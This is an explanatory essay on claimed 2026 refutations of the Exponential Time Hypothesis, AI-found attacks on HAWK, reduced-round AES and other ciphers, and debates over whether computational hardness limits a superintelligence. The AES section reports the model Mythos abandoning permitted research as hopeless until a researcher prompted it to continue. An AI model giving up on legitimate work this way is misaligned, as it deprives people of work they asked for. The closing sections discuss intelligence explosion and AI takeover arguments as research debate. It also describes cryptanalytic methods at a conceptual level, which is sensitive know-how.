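In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) explain OpenAI's algorithm with the formula "(x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃)". With 1 for true and 0 for false, it has five solutions: the four settings with x₂ = 1, and the one with x₂ = 0 and the other two variables equal to 1. The clauses share x₂, so the formula can't be split into independent parts. The algorithm replaces x₂ in the second clause with the blend (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃, where T is an adjustable number. It then writes "a or b" as a + b − ab, which is 1 if the clause is true and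 0 if it is false, multiplies the two clauses, and adds up the results for all eight settings to get 5 − 2T.

At T = 0 the formula is the original one, so the total is the number of solutions. At T = 1 the second clause becomes "x₃ or x₃", which no longer involves x₂. The formula then splits into a part with three solutions and a part with one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The total changes at a rate of −2 there, and a straight line through 3 with that slope reaches 5 at T = 0. For larger formulas the total is a polynomial of higher degree. The algorithm calculates the polynomial's value and several rates of change at points where the formula splits, then uses them to work out the value at T = 0.

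But a large formula never splits completely. At each chosen T, a clause may still depend on variables in another group, though only through a few sums, such as how many of that group's variables are true. The algorithm tries every combination of values for these sums. The rates of change also add computation, because the blend in the example changes at the rate x₃ − x₂, which again involves both parts. Most of OpenAI's proof shows how to keep this added computation small as the number of groups grows.

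### Anthropic's recursion

Anthropic's algorithm converts the formula into a network of K nodes in which every pair is linked, as Majdoddin (2026) describes in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. Each link carries a string of bits, and each node has a table with a number for each combination of strings on its links. Choosing a string for every link therefore selects one number from each table. The number of solutions is the product of these K numbers, summed over all possible choices.

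The algorithm rewrites this sum exactly by adding and subtracting simpler sums, each of which can be computed quickly in its own order. It then merges nodes into groups and applies the same method to the smaller network. Each level of this recursion squares the number of nodes and multiplies the exponent of the running time, measured per bit on the links, by about 1/√2. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent falls in proportion to 1/√log K, which accounts for the √log n in the final bound. This decrease is extremely slow, since halving the exponent takes K⁴ nodes and reducing it tenfold takes K¹⁰⁰.

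### Exhaustive search below 2^131071

OpenAI's paper doesn't state the input sizes at which its algorithms begin to differ from exhaustive search. Szeider calculated them from the paper's parameters in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. The algorithm with the adjustable T is exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables. A faster algorithm in an appendix, which combines tables along a network as Anthropic's does, is exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That is about 10^39,456, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

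The first algorithm divides the variables into about √(ln n)/(ln ln n)² groups. Even ignoring constant factors, this is less than two for every n from 12 to about 10^25,000, so the algorithm cannot split the variables at these sizes.

An algorithm that has stopped being exhaustive search may still be no faster. The table compares the thresholds that have been calculated for each.

| Algorithm | Formulas | Size | Below this size |
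|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, main text | All | 2^(10¹⁰) variables | It is exhaustive search (Szeider) |
| OpenAI, appendix | All | 2^131071 variables and clauses | It is exhaustive search (Szeider) |
| OpenAI, appendix | A bounded number of clauses per variable | 2^(10⁹) variables and clauses | Its proven bound is no better than 2ⁿ (Dias and Lima) |
| Anthropic, as improved by Majdoddin | As many clauses as variables | 2^420 clauses | Its proven bound does not beat the best older algorithms (Majdoddin) |
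| Anthropic, as improved by Majdoddin | All | 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables | Its estimated bound does not beat the best older algorithms (Majdoddin) |

Even the lowest figure, 2^420, exceeds the roughly 2^399 operations that Lloyd estimates the observable universe could have performed since the Big Bang, so no computer could have finished reading a formula that long. Both algorithms are therefore "galactic", meaning they are faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice.

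Even if the constant hidden in the O of the general bound were 1, the bound would fall below 1.307ⁿ only for formulas with more than 10⁷⁸ variables. Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's recursion gives any gain on general 3SAT for formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. OpenAI's appendix algorithm is outside this class, but Majdoddin estimates that it would still need about 2^370,000 variables to give a gain, even with improvements that seem justified but remain unproved.

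### What happened to the lower bounds

The refutation removed the reason for believing hundreds of lower bounds. Most of them could still be true, but some are definitely false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists problems that now have subexponential algorithms, including finding the largest set of points in a network with no links between them. Finding the largest set in which every two points are linked also has one, because swapping links and non-links turns one problem into the other. The hypothesis had implied that both take exponential time.

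Other problems don't benefit, because encoding them as 3SAT takes too many variables. For example, if the solution has to be a connected set of points, a natural encoding uses about n log n variables. Dividing that by √log n leaves an exponent of about n√log n, which makes the algorithm slower than trying all 2ⁿ sets. Lance Fortnow similarly writes in Computational Complexity that the best algorithm for the traveling salesman problem still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities.

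Brunner and colleagues propose returning to a hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. It holds that no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because n/√log n eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for every fixed ε > 0. They proved that the older hypothesis is equivalent to the same statement about 3SAT with n variables, and showed that it supports most of the old lower bounds with slightly smaller exponents. Under the hypothesis, a reduction that turns a formula of size s into a problem of size N = s^b rules out algorithms that solve the problem in 2^(N^(1/b−ε)) steps.

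| Problem | Time ruled out by the 1999 hypothesis | Time ruled out by the 1990 hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Color a network of n points with three colors | 2^(o(n)) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) |
| Visit every point of a network without crossings exactly once | 2^(o(√n)) | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| Choose one point from each row of a k by k grid so that every two have a link | 2^(o(k log k)) | 2^(k^(1−ε)) |

For the grid problem in the last row, the 1999 hypothesis ruled out any algorithm that takes 2^(O(k)) steps. The 1990 hypothesis does not rule this out, because it is too coarse to detect logarithmic factors in the exponent. A version of the strong hypothesis for clauses of unlimited length also remains open, but nobody knows how to derive the usual lower bounds from it.

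### The effect on one-way functions

Inverting any function f that has a circuit reduces to 3SAT, just as factoring does. The formula has one variable for each of the n input bits and one for each of the s gates, with a few short clauses per gate. If s is at least n, the new algorithms therefore take about 2^(C × s/√log s) steps for some constant C. Trying every input takes 2ⁿ evaluations of f, so the new algorithms are faster only if s is smaller than about n√(log s)/C, which means the circuit can't have many more gates than the input has bits.

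Ciphers use far larger circuits. One common circuit for AES with 128-bit keys has about 36,000 gates, so with C = 1 the exponent would be about 11,000, compared with 128 for trying every key. For a 2,048-bit RSA key, where multiplying the two primes takes about a million steps, the new algorithms are also much slower than trial division, let alone the number field sieve.

Some proposed one-way functions do have circuits whose size is proportional to the input. In 2000 Oded Goldreich suggested functions in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits. The refutation shows that inverting such a function never takes cⁿ steps for a fixed c above 1, provided the output isn't much longer than the input. But 2^(n/√log n) grows faster than any polynomial, so these functions could still be one-way, which only requires that no polynomial-time algorithm can invert them, and P ≠ NP could still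 be true. It also grows faster than 2 to the power nᵈ for every d below 1, so the strong one-way functions that Razborov and Rudich assumed could still exist.

### Classical attacks on structured lattices

Structured lattices are more exposed, because their symmetry allows a short encoding. In ordinary learning with errors, n equations in n secret numbers involve n² public numbers, and a direct encoding has to include all of them. In the structured version, Ring-LWE, the first list of n numbers determines the others, which are shifted copies with some signs reversed. The n equations then amount to one polynomial multiplication, for which there are fast methods.

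*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) describes an encoding whose size grows only in proportion to n when the other parameters are fixed. The title page credits ChatGPT, "with a lot of prompting from Nigel Paul Smart". In the simplest case, the secret consists of 0s and 1s, each error is one of W consecutive integers, and the modulus q is a power of 2 no smaller than 4W. The attack first reduces every number to its last ⌈log₂ W⌉ + 2 bits, which is 4 bits if W = 4. The probability that a wrong secret also fits is at most 2⁻ⁿ. Counting solutions with the new method then takes 2^(O(n/√log n)) steps on an ordinary computer, for any fixed W.

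The attack is subexponential only if the errors stay small as n grows. It uses OpenAI's theorem about combining tables, so that theorem's enormous thresholds apply to it too, and Smart says they rule out any practical gain. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, also mentions these "slightly subexponential-time attacks" and distinguishes them from Anthropic's quantum algorithm for structured lattices.

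Subexponential attacks don't always depend on the refutation. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026), published on September 29, gives a classical attack on unstructured learning with errors that takes 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)) steps for certain error sizes, where Θ hides constant factors. The attack does not directly apply to Kyber. In *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, kjfriedo reports that after the refutation, researchers in Bochum published a subexponential classical algorithm for discrete logarithms on elliptic curves. The best general attack before that took exponential time.

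### How much confidence the refutation should cost

The refutation is a serious warning about expert judgment. Alkan reports that Impagliazzo told *Science* most researchers had expected stricter versions of the hypothesis to fall first. The evidence for such conjectures is often only that attempts to refute them have failed. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published an old note on two other widely believed limits. The note supports them by saying that many people had tried to beat them and that Gasarch believed them. Mazor and Pass's proof weakens that kind of evidence, because researchers had missed an elementary 18-page argument for 27 years.

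The refutation did not speed up any computation that anyone can run. Researchers had mainly tried to lower the base of the exponential running time for 3-SAT, and their best result, 1.307ⁿ, still stands for formulas of any usable size. They were wrong about the running time as n grows without limit, where the exponent is smaller than they expected by a factor that grows more slowly than √log n. The security of fixed-length cryptographic keys did not depend on that factor.

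The failure of the Exponential Time Hypothesis counts most against assumptions that specify an exact rate of growth, and much less against the assumption that a problem takes more than polynomial time. It gives little information about running times between polynomial and exponential. For a 3SAT formula with 10,000 variables, an algorithm that took 2^√n steps would need 2¹⁰⁰, compared with about 2^3,860 for the best older method. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists.

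## AI attacks on cryptography in 2026

The new 3SAT algorithms are slower than older attacks against every key in use, but AI systems also attacked cryptography directly in 2026. In July, Anthropic published attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview found on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened form of AES. In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for structured lattices. In December, US agencies and two AI companies disclosed that AI had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use, but they did not name the affected systems.

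### A hidden symmetry in HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme based on lattices. The owner of a private key uses it to sign files, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures. In 2022 NIST asked cryptographers for additional signature schemes that would resist quantum computers, and HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years before Mythos attacked it.

HAWK hides a simple grid in hundreds of dimensions. In two dimensions, the grid consists of all points with whole-number coordinates, and you can reach every point by adding and subtracting copies of the arrows a = (2, 1) and b = (1, 1). The private key corresponds to the arrows' coordinates. The public key corresponds to their squared lengths, 5 and 2, and the product a·b, which is 3. Anyone can work back from 5, 2 and 3 to whole-number coordinates that give those values, but nobody has published a fast way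 to do this for hundreds of arrows. Cryptographers call this the lattice isomorphism problem.

An automorphism is a way of moving a lattice onto itself without changing any distances. Reversing both arrows is an obvious one. Swapping the two axes of the grid is another, but harder to spot from the public numbers. It leaves b in place and turns a into 3b − a, which has the same squared length as a, since 9 × 2 − 6 × 3 + 5 = 5. Knowing this swap reveals something about where the hidden axes lie. Researchers had already proved that an efficient way to find a nontrivial automorphism of HAWK's lattice would make an attack possible, but they did not know whether an attacker could find one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos found one.

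For the small version HAWK-256, the expected number of operations needed to recover a private key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's program should take about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. At the old operation count, the same server would have needed about 28,000 years. For HAWK-512, the attack lowers the security from 128 bits to at most 108. A machine performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would still need about ten million years to complete 2¹⁰⁸ operations.

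Anthropic says the attack halves HAWK's key strength, meaning keys must be twice as long to restore the intended security, but the number of bits of security falls by less than half in both versions. The attack still takes exponential time and does not work on other lattice schemes.

Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing fees. Several copies of Mythos worked together and had access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to use it, and the two eventually agreed that it worked. The supervising researcher knew theoretical computer science but did not specialize in lattices, and mostly advised on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas.

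Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on July 28. No product used HAWK, and it was still a NIST candidate when The Hacker News reported the result. But doubling the key size would remove many of the reasons for choosing HAWK over its competitors.

### Seven rounds of AES

The second July result concerns AES-128 with only seven of its ten rounds. Cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos made the best attack of its kind on the seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster.

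The attack is a meet-in-the-middle attack, which saves time by using a large table. The textbook example is a message encrypted twice with two different 56-bit keys, where trying every pair of keys would take 2¹¹² attempts. An attacker who knows one message and its encrypted form can instead encrypt the message with every possible first key, store the results in a table, and then decrypt the encrypted form with every possible second key until a result matches one in the table. This takes only about 2⁵⁷ operations, plus the memory for the table.

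In the earlier attack on seven-round AES, one stage had to try 256 possible values and look up each in the table. Mythos found a fingerprint of the data that is the same for all 256, so a single lookup is enough. Similarly, if someone adds the same unknown amount to every number in a list, the differences between the numbers don't change, so an attacker can compare the differences without guessing the amount. The new fingerprint takes longer to compute, but Mythos found other savings that make up for much of this.

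The attack has no practical use. The earlier work it builds on assumes the attacker can get the key's owner to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice. At a billion messages a second, encrypting them would take more than 10¹⁵ years.

Mythos did much of this work alone, but it first needed prompting to try. Its early runs ended when it concluded there was nothing to find, and in one message it described the reduced cipher as "just genuinely hard". A researcher replied that models tend not to try because they think the problem is impossible, and Claude then rewrote its own working instructions to look for new ideas. The researcher set seven rounds as the target. Three more substantive prompts followed, with instructions to keep that target and aim for a publishable result, but none contained any mathematics. Mythos found the fingerprint three days later and produced about a billion tokens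 in total.

People took longer to check the result than the model took to find it. Two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. Anyone can test the HAWK attack by generating a key and seeing whether the program recovers it, but nobody can run the AES attack, so the evidence for it is a written argument.

Anthropic also described preliminary attacks on reduced versions of two other ciphers, LEA and Serpent. LEA is an international standard for devices with little computing power.

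| Target | Attack | Cost before | Cost after | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Recovers the private key | 2⁶⁴ operations | 2³⁸ operations | Feasible, but nobody uses HAWK |
| HAWK-512 | Recovers the private key | 2¹²⁸ operations | At most 2¹⁰⁸ operations | None |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | Recovers the key from chosen messages | Best earlier attack of this kind | 200 to 800 times less | None |
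| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | Recovers the key from encrypted messages | 2⁸⁶ operations, 2⁹⁸ message pairs | Under an hour on a desktop computer, fewer than 2³⁰ messages | None for the full cipher |
| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | Recovers the key | 2⁹⁰ decryptions, more than 2⁷⁰ message pairs | Practical to run | None for the full cipher |

The model made much less progress on other targets. It improved attacks on the cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1 by less than a factor of ten each, and it did not break full AES.

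### The quantum algorithm for structured lattices

On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some structured-lattice problems, including versions of learning with errors. The problems use module lattices. A module lattice of rank k is made up of a k by k arrangement of n by n blocks like the one in Ring-LWE, and in each block the first n numbers determine the rest. In ML-KEM, the standardized form of Kyber, n is 256 and k is 2, 3 or 4. When k is 2, 1,024 numbers determine a table of 262,144. This structure makes the scheme fast and also gives an attacker patterns to exploit.

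CIRG, which had received the results two weeks earlier, gives the running time as

n^(poly(k) × log n),

apart from polynomial factors, where poly(k) is a polynomial in the rank. For a fixed rank this is n^(O(log n)), which theorists call quasi-polynomial time. If n is 2²⁰, or about a million, then n³ is 2⁶⁰ and n^(log₂ n) is 2⁴⁰⁰, while 2ⁿ has an exponent of more than a million.

This is a much larger change than the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which lowered the exponent for 3SAT only slightly. Quasi-polynomial time still grows faster than any polynomial, so the affected problems could remain hard in the sense required for one-way functions. But it grows more slowly than 2 to the power nᶜ for every constant c > 0. So if the attacker has a quantum computer, these problems cannot provide the strong one-way functions that Razborov and Rudich assumed.

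The algorithm is useless at real key sizes. CIRG estimates that it needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to attack the smallest version of ML-KEM or of ML-DSA, the matching signature standard. Older attacks on these schemes need far fewer operations and are still impractical. With n = 256, n^(log₂ n) is only 2⁶⁴, a number of operations that a determined attacker could manage, so the factors that the formula leaves unspecified must multiply the exponent of 64 by more than 15.

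The formula gives a large speedup as n grows with k fixed, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by increasing k and leaving n at 256. The bound is then 2 to the power of 64 × poly(k), which is at least exponential in k.

CIRG expects improvements soon, and says the key question is whether they will make schemes in use easier to break. There is a lot of room for improvement. If someone reduced the multiplier from more than 15 to 2, an attack at n = 256 would take about 2¹²⁸ quantum operations. No known theorem rules this out or suggests that it is possible.

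Anthropic also reported finding no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, structured or unstructured, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. Other results in the same collection strengthened the theoretical basis for unstructured lattices. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that schemes built on them are secure against quantum computers. NIST (2026) assessed the results Anthropic reported and stated on December 3 that it "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards.

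The same research covered both families and found a quantum speedup only where the lattice had extra symmetry, which makes the contrast between them useful evidence. It is weaker evidence that unstructured lattices are secure, because CIRG's assessment does not report how much effort went into attacking them.

### What agencies and companies state about cryptography in use

The December announcements concern different discoveries. On December 2, alongside its call for a faster move to post-quantum (quantum-resistant) cryptography, the NSA issued a joint statement with two other US cybersecurity bodies. They wrote that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. (Both NIST and the NSA call AI "Super Intelligence" in these documents, but they are describing the companies' current models.)

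Paoletto notes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA did not identify the affected systems or explain the discoveries. The agency's guidance told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that the government has not approved for its own use, some of which, Matishak and Martin report, are widely used to secure websites. British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw no immediate threat, according to a report quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026).

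On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a programming error would not remove them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the November papers on lattices. The companies named no algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

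Both companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. An attack that is impractical today may still justify an early change, because replacing cryptography takes years and an adversary can store encrypted data now to read later.

### What unnamed sources and outside experts say

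On December 7, the *New York Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that AI models had found a major weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography. Tangermann (2026) writes in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* that Anthropic had known about it since at least October and that OpenAI replicated it in November. This differs slightly from the joint statement, which says that the two companies found weaknesses separately. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) adds that exploiting the weakness does not require a quantum computer.

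Stone (2026), in *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness*, notes that the *Times* could not determine how serious the weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography was, and that one source thought only a weaker version of the cryptography was exposed. No company or agency has said that the curve used by Bitcoin is affected.

Some experts had already suspected that the attack affected elliptic curves. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, concluded from the algorithms the NSA guidance singled out that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, while RSA and a larger curve, P-384, might be adequate for now. He also expected the attack to work on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would pose little threat without better quantum hardware, and the NSA had not mentioned any. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet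 company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him of a break in P-256, a NIST-approved 256-bit curve that much of the internet uses. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, repeats Schneier's warning that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They may call a scheme broken if an attack needs even slightly less computation than expected, even if nobody could carry out the attack.

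For a 256-bit curve, the best published attack takes about 2¹²⁸ operations. If a new attack took 2¹⁰⁸, a machine performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about ten million years to find one key. If it took 2⁸⁰, the same machine would need two weeks. Both would count as breaks, and the public reports do not indicate which is closer to the truth. Either would be an important discovery, because elliptic-curve keys can be so short only while nobody has a much better attack.

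From March 15, 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). These authorities vouch for the identity of websites, so a forger who recovered one of their private keys could impersonate many sites. Visitors to a site that still depends on such a key will see a full-page warning. Google mentions "emerging attacks" but does not describe one. The decision is consistent with Schneier's and Valsorda's accounts, but a company might have made the same change as a precaution after reading only the NSA's advice.

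### Structure, scrutiny and unpublished attempts

The published attacks on complete schemes in 2026 all exploited algebraic structure. HAWK had an unused symmetry, and module lattices have repeating blocks. If the press reports are right, elliptic curves are another example. Against ciphers with little such structure, the published breakthroughs affect only versions with some rounds removed. The pattern was similar in earlier decades, when people broke the knapsack cryptosystem and SIKE but not AES.

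The amount of earlier human work also matters. The attack on 13-round LEA reduced the data required from 2⁹⁸ message pairs to fewer than 2³⁰ messages, a far larger improvement than the one for AES. Both ciphers have little algebraic structure, but cryptographers have studied AES much more closely. Anthropic expects that many less-studied ciphers still have weaknesses that models will soon be able to find.

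The published successes do not show how many attempts failed. A company that attacked ten schemes and broke one could publish the same paper as one that attacked two hundred and broke one. The number of failed attempts also affects how much to trust the schemes that survived. By Laplace's rule, a scheme that has withstood five equally serious campaigns has a 1 in 7 chance of falling to the next, and one that has withstood a hundred has a 1 in 102 chance. CIRG has therefore asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each.

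Even a reported failure may mean little if the model gave up early. If the AES researcher had accepted Claude's first answer, the record would have shown that a leading model examined the reduced cipher and found nothing. The researcher instead wrote Claude a few sentences of encouragement, which were enough to change the result.

Companies also choose which results to publish. On October 16, Anthropic announced that Claude had traced the seeds, the numbers used to generate P-256 and related curves, to timestamps (*Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, 2026). The NSA had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, and some people worried that it had tried many until one produced a curve with a secret weakness. Anthropic told readers that they had no reason to do anything differently. If the *Times* account is correct, Anthropic learned of a real weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography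 that same month or earlier. The finding about the seeds can still be true, since a curve that was chosen honestly can have a mathematical weakness that nobody knew about.

Even less of this research may soon be made public. Reuters reported on December 6, citing two unnamed sources, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. According to the story, which Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at significant findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said publicly that the government is right to make such decisions.

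The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent pseudorandom functions, argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The joint statement cites this view with approval, though both companies are also restricting how their models help customers attack widely used cryptography. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that American ones could not.

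If the reports of a pause are accurate, the lack of new published attacks on RSA or AES since October is weak evidence that these systems can resist the latest models, because the companies may have tried and failed, found something they cannot publish, or stopped trying.

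## Arguments over whether hardness constrains a superintelligence

If RSA, AES or some successor resists every future AI, even a superintelligence has limits. People disagree about how much those limits would matter. Their arguments often conflate three claims: that hardness limits what any mind can do, that it slows the growth of AI, and that it protects humans from more capable machines.

Each claim could be true without the others. The exponential difficulty of chess on large boards limits every player, but programs still beat human champions on the ordinary board. Factoring large numbers might stay infeasible forever without slowing AI research, because designing a better AI does not require it. An AI that had stopped improving could still be far more capable than people.

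### The difficulty of designing a better mind

In 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that a machine smarter than people would design a still smarter one, which would do the same in even less time. This is the idea of an intelligence explosion. Another novelist, Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, argues that the process would fizzle out:

1. A designer that is twice as intelligent can do twice as much design work in the same time.
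2. A mind that is twice as intelligent takes more than twice as much work to design.
3. So each generation improves on the last by a smaller percentage, and progress levels off.

Naam supports the second premise with an analogy from chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, but chemists still cannot model most molecules exactly. Even their fastest approximate methods take four times as long when the system doubles in size.

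Suppose that doubling a mind's intelligence makes it four times as hard to design, and that a team with intelligence 1 builds an AI with intelligence 2. In the same time, the AI can do twice the team's work, which is enough to design a mind √2 times as intelligent as itself, with intelligence 2.83. That gain is about 40%, the next two are 19% and 9%, and intelligence levels off at 4.

In Naam's original version, from early 2014 or before, the AI's successor was only 70% as intelligent as the AI. Gwern objects in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could do better by copying itself. The revised figures avoid this problem, but they still end at four times the intelligence of the whole team. Gwern thinks an intelligence explosion matters because it ends above human level, whether or not it could go on forever.

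The final level also depends heavily on how much harder a mind becomes to design when its intelligence doubles. The same calculation would end at 8 if doubling made the design 2.8 times as hard, and at 2,048 if it made the design 2.14 times as hard.

The leveling off in Naam's calculation comes partly from an assumption unrelated to hardness, that every AI designs its successor from scratch, in the same time and on the same hardware. Suppose instead that each AI builds on earlier work, that reaching intelligence I takes I² units of work in total, and that an AI with intelligence I does I units a year. Raising I by 1 then takes about 2I more units, or about two years, so intelligence rises by half a unit a year without limit. If the AI's hardware also grows in proportion to its intelligence, it does I² units of work a year, and its intelligence grows exponentially.

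The same difficulty can therefore produce a plateau, steady growth or an explosion. In all three cases, growth stays slow if the difficulty rises exponentially with intelligence. Naam thinks the difficulty could rise that way, but nobody has measured how it rises.

Naam also cites the chipmaker Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. Those processors helped design the next generation, yet the doubling time stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that feedback alone doesn't cause an explosion. Progress didn't level off either, because the industry kept adding resources. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling chip density had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

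*Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) argues that an intelligence explosion would require implausible growth. In *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) compares the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilizations by multiplying several factors that nobody knows precisely.

### Small advantages on hard problems

Gwern also reconstructs a more general argument that even a very intelligent machine would change little. On this argument, most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals. Those cases bring only slightly larger rewards, which have small long-term effects.

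The first premise is mistaken because a problem that is hard in the worst case may not be hard in the usual case. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of just three artificial neurons can fit a given set of examples perfectly. Engineers can still train networks with hundreds of billions of adjustable weights because they don't need a perfect fit. Satisfiability solvers and protein prediction succeed for similar reasons.

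Randomness helps too. The usual test for whether a large number is prime makes random checks, and each check exposes a composite number with probability at least 3/4. The chance that a composite number passes 50 checks is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, smaller than the chance of a hardware fault. People can also change the problem. A warehouse robot may navigate worse than a human worker, but its owner can put barcodes on the floor to guide it.

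The premises about rewards fail in contests, where a player only has to be better than its opponent. Gwern gives the example of Magnus Carlsen, whose peak chess rating was 2882, and the 2016 program Komodo, rated 3358. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^((2882−3358)/400)), or about 0.94 points per game. If one ignores draws, Komodo would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time, even though neither player is anywhere near perfect. Gwern quotes Aaronson's similar point that robots could defeat humanity with better rules of thumb than people have, without being able to solve arbitrary NP problems quickly.

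Animal brains suggest that large effects can follow even when returns diminish. A cat has about 760 million neurons, nearly eleven times as many as a mouse, but doesn't seem eleven times as clever. Humans have 113 times as many neurons as cats and now control most of the planet, however steeply the returns diminished. Software has the further advantage that people can copy it. Producing a human Go champion takes a large pool of children and about 15 years of training, while a champion program can be copied as quickly as any other file of its size.

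These replies refute the conclusion that hardness would make a superintelligence unimportant. An agent can win every contest and still improve slowly, so the replies have much less bearing on how quickly a superintelligence would improve.

### More hardware and better ideas

Gwern points out that Naam holds computing resources fixed, although a capable AI could obtain more. How much the extra hardware would help depends on the algorithm. The table assumes a budget of 2⁶⁰ steps, which a machine performing 10¹⁸ operations a second completes in just over a second.

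| Steps for a problem of size n | Largest n within the budget | Largest n with 1,000 times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 60 | about 70 |
| 1.307ⁿ (the best usable 3SAT guarantee) | 155 | 181 |
| 2^(n/2) | 120 | about 140 |
| n² | 1.1 billion | 34 billion |

If an algorithm takes 2ⁿ steps to solve a problem of size n, a thousandfold increase in computing raises the largest solvable n by only about 10, because 1,000 is about 2¹⁰. Switching to an algorithm that takes 2^(n/2) steps doubles the largest solvable n on the same hardware, for example from 60 to 120. Reaching 120 with the old algorithm would require 2⁶⁰ times as much computing, which would take 60 years if capacity doubled every year.

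In 1974, Ellis Horowitz and Sartaj Sahni found an improvement of this kind for the knapsack problem, using the same meet-in-the-middle idea as the attack on double encryption. Their method splits a list of 100 numbers in half and matches the 2⁵⁰ possible sums of one half against those of the other, instead of trying all 2¹⁰⁰ selections.

A machine that only had more hardware than people would gain little on exponential problems. It might gain a lot from better methods, if they exist. For guessing a key, Grover's algorithm is already about as fast as any quantum method can be, and doubling the key's length cancels its whole gain. For most other problems, nobody knows how many improvements remain.

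The table also helps explain a disagreement about self-improvement. Barak and Edelman, who both took part in the 2022 experiments on learning parities, argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that if a system's performance depends mainly on data and computing power, it cannot keep improving just by rewriting its own code. They cite scaling laws, formulas that describe how a network's errors fall as its resources grow. In one well-known formula from 2020, a language model's error falls as the 0.05 power of its training computation, so a thousand times as much computation lowers the error by only about 29%.

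*10 quick takes about AGI* replies that such laws describe particular network designs and training methods. A better method could follow a different curve, as a 2^(n/2) algorithm does in the table. Barak and Edelman's argument therefore holds only if better methods contribute much less than additional resources. They suggest that a self-improving AI would then mainly have to acquire hardware, which requires factories and electricity as well as thought.

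### Learning to behave like a human

A different argument implies that AI will stop well short of superintelligence. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that no feasible method can learn human-like behavior from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any learning method, present or future, and can draw flawless examples of human behavior. Each example pairs a situation s, written as n bits, with a behavior b that a person might show in it.

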